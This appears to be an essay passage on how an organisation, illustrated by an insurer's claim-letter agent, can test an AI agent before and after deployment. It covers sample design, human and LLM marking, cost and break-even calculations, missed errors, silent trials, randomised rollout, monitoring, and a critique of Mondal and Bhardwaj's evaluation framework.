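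The sample doesn't have to be huge. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) drew about 7,000 checks from 200 applications and sorted the errors by type. On average, 76% of the model's checks needed no human intervention. Checks on the same application are related, though, so these 7,000 are weaker evidence than 7,000 separate cases.

A random sample will contain few of the rare cases where a mistake is most expensive. If 5% of claims involve an injury, 100 random claims will include only about five. The insurer can instead test 100 ordinary claims and 50 injury claims, then weight the results by how common each type is. Suppose reviewers accept 52 of the ordinary letters and 6 of the injury letters. The simple average is 58/150, or 39%, but the insurer should expect an acceptance rate in practice of 0.95 × 52% + 0.05 × 12% = 50%.

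The insurer should decide what counts as an acceptable letter before anyone sees the agent's work. Otherwise, reviewers may relax the standard for a fluent letter. A workable standard is that a senior handler would send the letter unchanged and that it includes a few compulsory items, such as the correct payment and the deadline for appeal.

Two people should mark some of the letters independently to see whether they apply the standard in the same way. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the first study of Penda Health's tool in Kenya. They gave 108 physicians examples of each score and had two physicians rate about a quarter of the 5,666 sampled visits.

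An LLM judge can mark more letters, but the insurer would first have to compare its marks with people's. In the Penda study, the tool reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1 and by 13% according to the physicians. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes benchmarks built from one company's own requests, recommends rechecking judges against human markers for each new organisation or language.

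Finally, the insurer keeps the test claims private to avoid contamination. It also sets some of them aside while staff improve the agent's prompt, because the best score among twenty prompts will be partly due to luck.

Most of the cost of this test is marking. If marking a letter carefully costs $20 in staff time, marking 150 letters, and a quarter of them a second time, costs about $3,750. Preparing the files and removing personal details costs extra.

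### Compare the agent with current practice

An acceptance rate of 50% for the agent's letters should be compared with the rate for handlers' own letters, which might not all pass either. METR's maintainers, for example, turned down about a third of the human code they reviewed. The insurer should therefore mix handlers' letters with the agent's and hide from the reviewers which is which. First drafts make a fairer comparison than old letters that colleagues may have corrected.

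The insurer can then estimate what each claim would cost. The agent costs $3 per claim and a review costs $10. If handlers redo every rejected letter by hand, and a is the share of letters they accept, then

expected cost = 3 + 10 + 60(1 − a).

At 50% acceptance, the expected cost is $43 per claim, a saving of $17. The agent breaks even when 13 + 60(1 − a) = 60, where a is the acceptance rate, so a = 13/60, or about 22%. Injury claims have an acceptance rate of only 12%, so the insurer would do better to send them straight to a handler. With 150 test claims, the 50% rate has a margin of error of about nine points, which puts the expected cost between roughly $37 and $49. Even this small test shows a saving, if the costs are right.

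If a review costs $40, the same agent loses money. The expected cost rises to $73, and the agent would break even only if the insurer accepted about 72% of the letters. Making the agent more accurate or its letters quicker to check would help.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to professional tasks that cost an average of $361 to do by hand and $86 to review. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to a professional's 12.5% of the time, and the total cost of using it was about 11% higher than doing the work by hand. They preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time, and the total cost was about 15% lower than by hand.

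These figures assume that an expert redoes every piece of work that isn't better than a professional's. That is probably too strict, because other experts most often judged GPT-5's losing work to be acceptable but weaker. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5 would make the work 1.12 times as fast if experts redid all the losing work, but 3.56 times as fast if none of it needed repair. The insurer should therefore measure how long handlers take to fix rejected letters, since many may need only one new paragraph.

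### Add the errors that reviewers miss

The $43 figure is based on the assumption that reviewers catch every error. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Omissions may be especially easy to miss because, as *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out, a reader has to notice that something is absent.

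Suppose that using the agent leads to two more seriously wrong letters per 100 claims than handlers would send on their own. The cost of each wrong letter then determines whether the agent is worth having:

| Situation, at 50% acceptance | Agent | Review | Redone work | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review, no missed errors | $3 | $10 | $30 | $0 | $43 |
| Slow review, no missed errors | $3 | $40 | $30 | $0 | $73 |
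| Quick review, missed errors cost $500 each | $3 | $10 | $30 | $10 | $53 |
| Quick review, missed errors cost $1,500 each | $3 | $10 | $30 | $30 | $73 |

Lijo suggests reporting the error cost at which the decision changes, so that readers can compare it with their own. Here that cost is 17/0.02, or $850. He applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. Using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

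Rare errors are hard to measure. If the insurer audits k finished letters and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/k. After 100 letters with no serious errors, the rate could still be 3%. At $1,500 per error, that would cost $45 per claim, more than the $17 the insurer saves. It would need about 265 letters with no serious errors to be 95% confident that errors cost less than the saving.

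The insurer can also put known errors into some drafts to see how many its reviewers catch. It shouldn't tell them beforehand how accurate the agent is supposed to be. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports when it was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, and in none when it was told the true rate of 30%. People may react differently, but a handler who has heard a vendor claim 97% accuracy has an obvious reason to check less.

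### Run the agent without acting on its output

If the agent passes these tests, the insurer can run it on new claims as they arrive while handlers work as usual. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. It tests the agent on current files, including scans that haven't been cleaned up, without affecting customers.

Handlers should make their own decision before seeing the agent's. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital finalised each decision before they could ask the chatbot. When the agent and a handler disagree, a third person should judge the two decisions without knowing which is the agent's, because the handler may be wrong.

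*STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. The evaluations used very different methods, and the review found no clear guidelines for running them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). There is also little evidence from live tests of language models. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found almost no prospective trials of generative systems.

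For the insurer, running the agent on 500 claims would cost $1,500 in fees, plus the work of connecting it to the claims system and marking a sample of letters. The test would save nothing, because handlers would still do all the work, but it would cost less than a live trial that fails.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the agent, and it may miss technical problems too. Penda's staff tested their tool extensively before launch, but they didn't discover that it often responded too slowly until they watched clinicians use it live. The number of simultaneous requests had grown, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

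### Randomise a limited rollout and keep monitoring

The insurer can then give the agent to a random half of the handlers in each office and compare the two groups, as in the uplift trials of doctors and programmers. It should measure the total time until a letter goes out, and have someone who doesn't know which handlers used the agent audit finished letters from both groups. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop the trial, such as a certain number of wrongly refused claims.

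Penda assigned its clinicians in this way. For clinicians without the tool, it recorded the alerts but didn't show them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious alerts unresolved than those without it. Penda then added coaching, champions at each clinic and individual feedback, and the tool's effect grew. An insurer that judged its agent on the first four weeks might therefore reject it too early. But Penda's results come from the tool and the coaching together, so a buyer that installs a similar tool without coaching should expect a smaller effect.

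Measuring errors requires a larger trial than measuring time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 3%, the insurer would need to audit about 770 letters in each group. At $20 per letter, the audits would cost roughly $31,000, which is what the insurer would save on about 1,800 claims at $17 each. That expense makes sense for an insurer with 50,000 claims a year but not for one with 2,000, which could instead keep reviewing every letter in full.

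After the rollout, the insurer should keep auditing a random sample of letters each month, which would cost $400 for 20 letters. It should also rerun the private test whenever the model or prompt changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts and the documents change. Research offers less guidance on monitoring than on the earlier steps. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

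### Mondal and Bhardwaj's framework

The insurer's calculation treats handlers' abilities as fixed and all handlers as alike. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluation should measure how using AI changes people's abilities. They blame the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness on three recurring failures:

- Proxy displacement means treating an easy measurement as if it were the real goal. One of their examples is code from the assistant Copilot, about 40% of which contained a known type of security flaw, something that ordinary tests of whether code works don't measure.
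- Temporal collapse means treating success with AI today as a lasting ability. A student may finish an assignment with a chatbot and be unable to do a similar one alone a month later.
- Distributional concealment means reporting an average that hides who does badly. The insurer's 50% acceptance rate, for instance, hides the 12% for injury claims.

They define utility as capability after using the system minus capability before:

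U = C_after − C_before.

C is a list of measurements, such as speed, accuracy and skill without AI, for a particular person, goal, setting and time. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep the measurements separate because a single combined number can hide a loss in one of them.

The "before" in the formula can mean what the person could do before ever using the system, or what they can currently do without it. Suppose a handler closed six claims a day before the agent arrived. Six months later, she closes eight a day with it and five without it. Compared with her earlier self, she closes two more claims a day with the agent and one fewer without it. Compared with her current unaided work, she closes three more a day with the agent. The second comparison makes the agent look better because she has become worse at working without it, so an organisation that cares about its staff's skills needs both comparisons.

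The framework has four stages:

1. List the people affected and what each is trying to achieve.
2. Define the abilities that matter to each group and choose valid measurements of them.
3. Predict how using AI could change those abilities, for example through lost practice or too much trust in its answers.
4. Measure the changes over time and for each group, comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and check whether the predicted causes are at work.

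To make this practical, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose registering a plan before deployment, simulating users, and taking quick measurements tailored to each type of user. Their example is an invented company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports an 89% pass rate and 32% faster work. Under the framework, however, the assistant's utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. These figures are also invented, so they illustrate a possible result but are not evidence that the method works. Like Wang and colleagues' product of four quotients, the framework is still a proposal.

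The real cases behind it are also mixed. Mondal and Bhardwaj count 28, but give the number as 25 and 24 elsewhere in the paper. Several involve older predictive systems rather than language models, such as the Epic model for detecting sepsis, the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending and SafeRent's tenant-screening score. These are good examples of choosing the wrong measure, but weak evidence about how today's models perform at work. All the cases are failures, so they can't show how often a high benchmark score goes with a useful product.

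The simulated users are the least convincing part of this approach, because simulated patients matched real people poorly in the Oxford medical trial. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that simulations need checking against real deployment data, but an organisation with enough of that data may no longer need the simulation.

Even so, the first stage and the separate results for each group are useful and add little to the cost of a trial. The insurer could separate the results for new and experienced handlers and, after six months, ask both groups to handle a few claims without the agent. If new handlers can no longer spot a doubtful claim by themselves, they can't reliably review the agent's letters either.

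### What a published result should state

Few buyers can afford to run every step on every model, so they will continue to rely partly on other people's tests. The recommendations by Bean and colleagues are mainly for benchmark designers. To judge whether a result applies to its own work, a buyer needs to know:

- where the tasks came from, how the testers chose them, and which kinds of work they left out
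- the model version, harness, settings and date of the test
- what counted as acceptable work, who judged it, and how often two judges agreed
- how people did on the same tasks without the model, or with the tool they already use
- the price of running the model and, separately, the time people spent on prompting, reviewing and repairing its work
- how many errors remained in the finished work after review, with and without the model
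- the number of tasks and people, the margin of error, and which average the headline uses (Lijo shows that METR's 2025 data support a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on the average)
- separate results for different kinds of task and user, including rare cases where mistakes are expensive
- who paid for the test, and whether they sell the model
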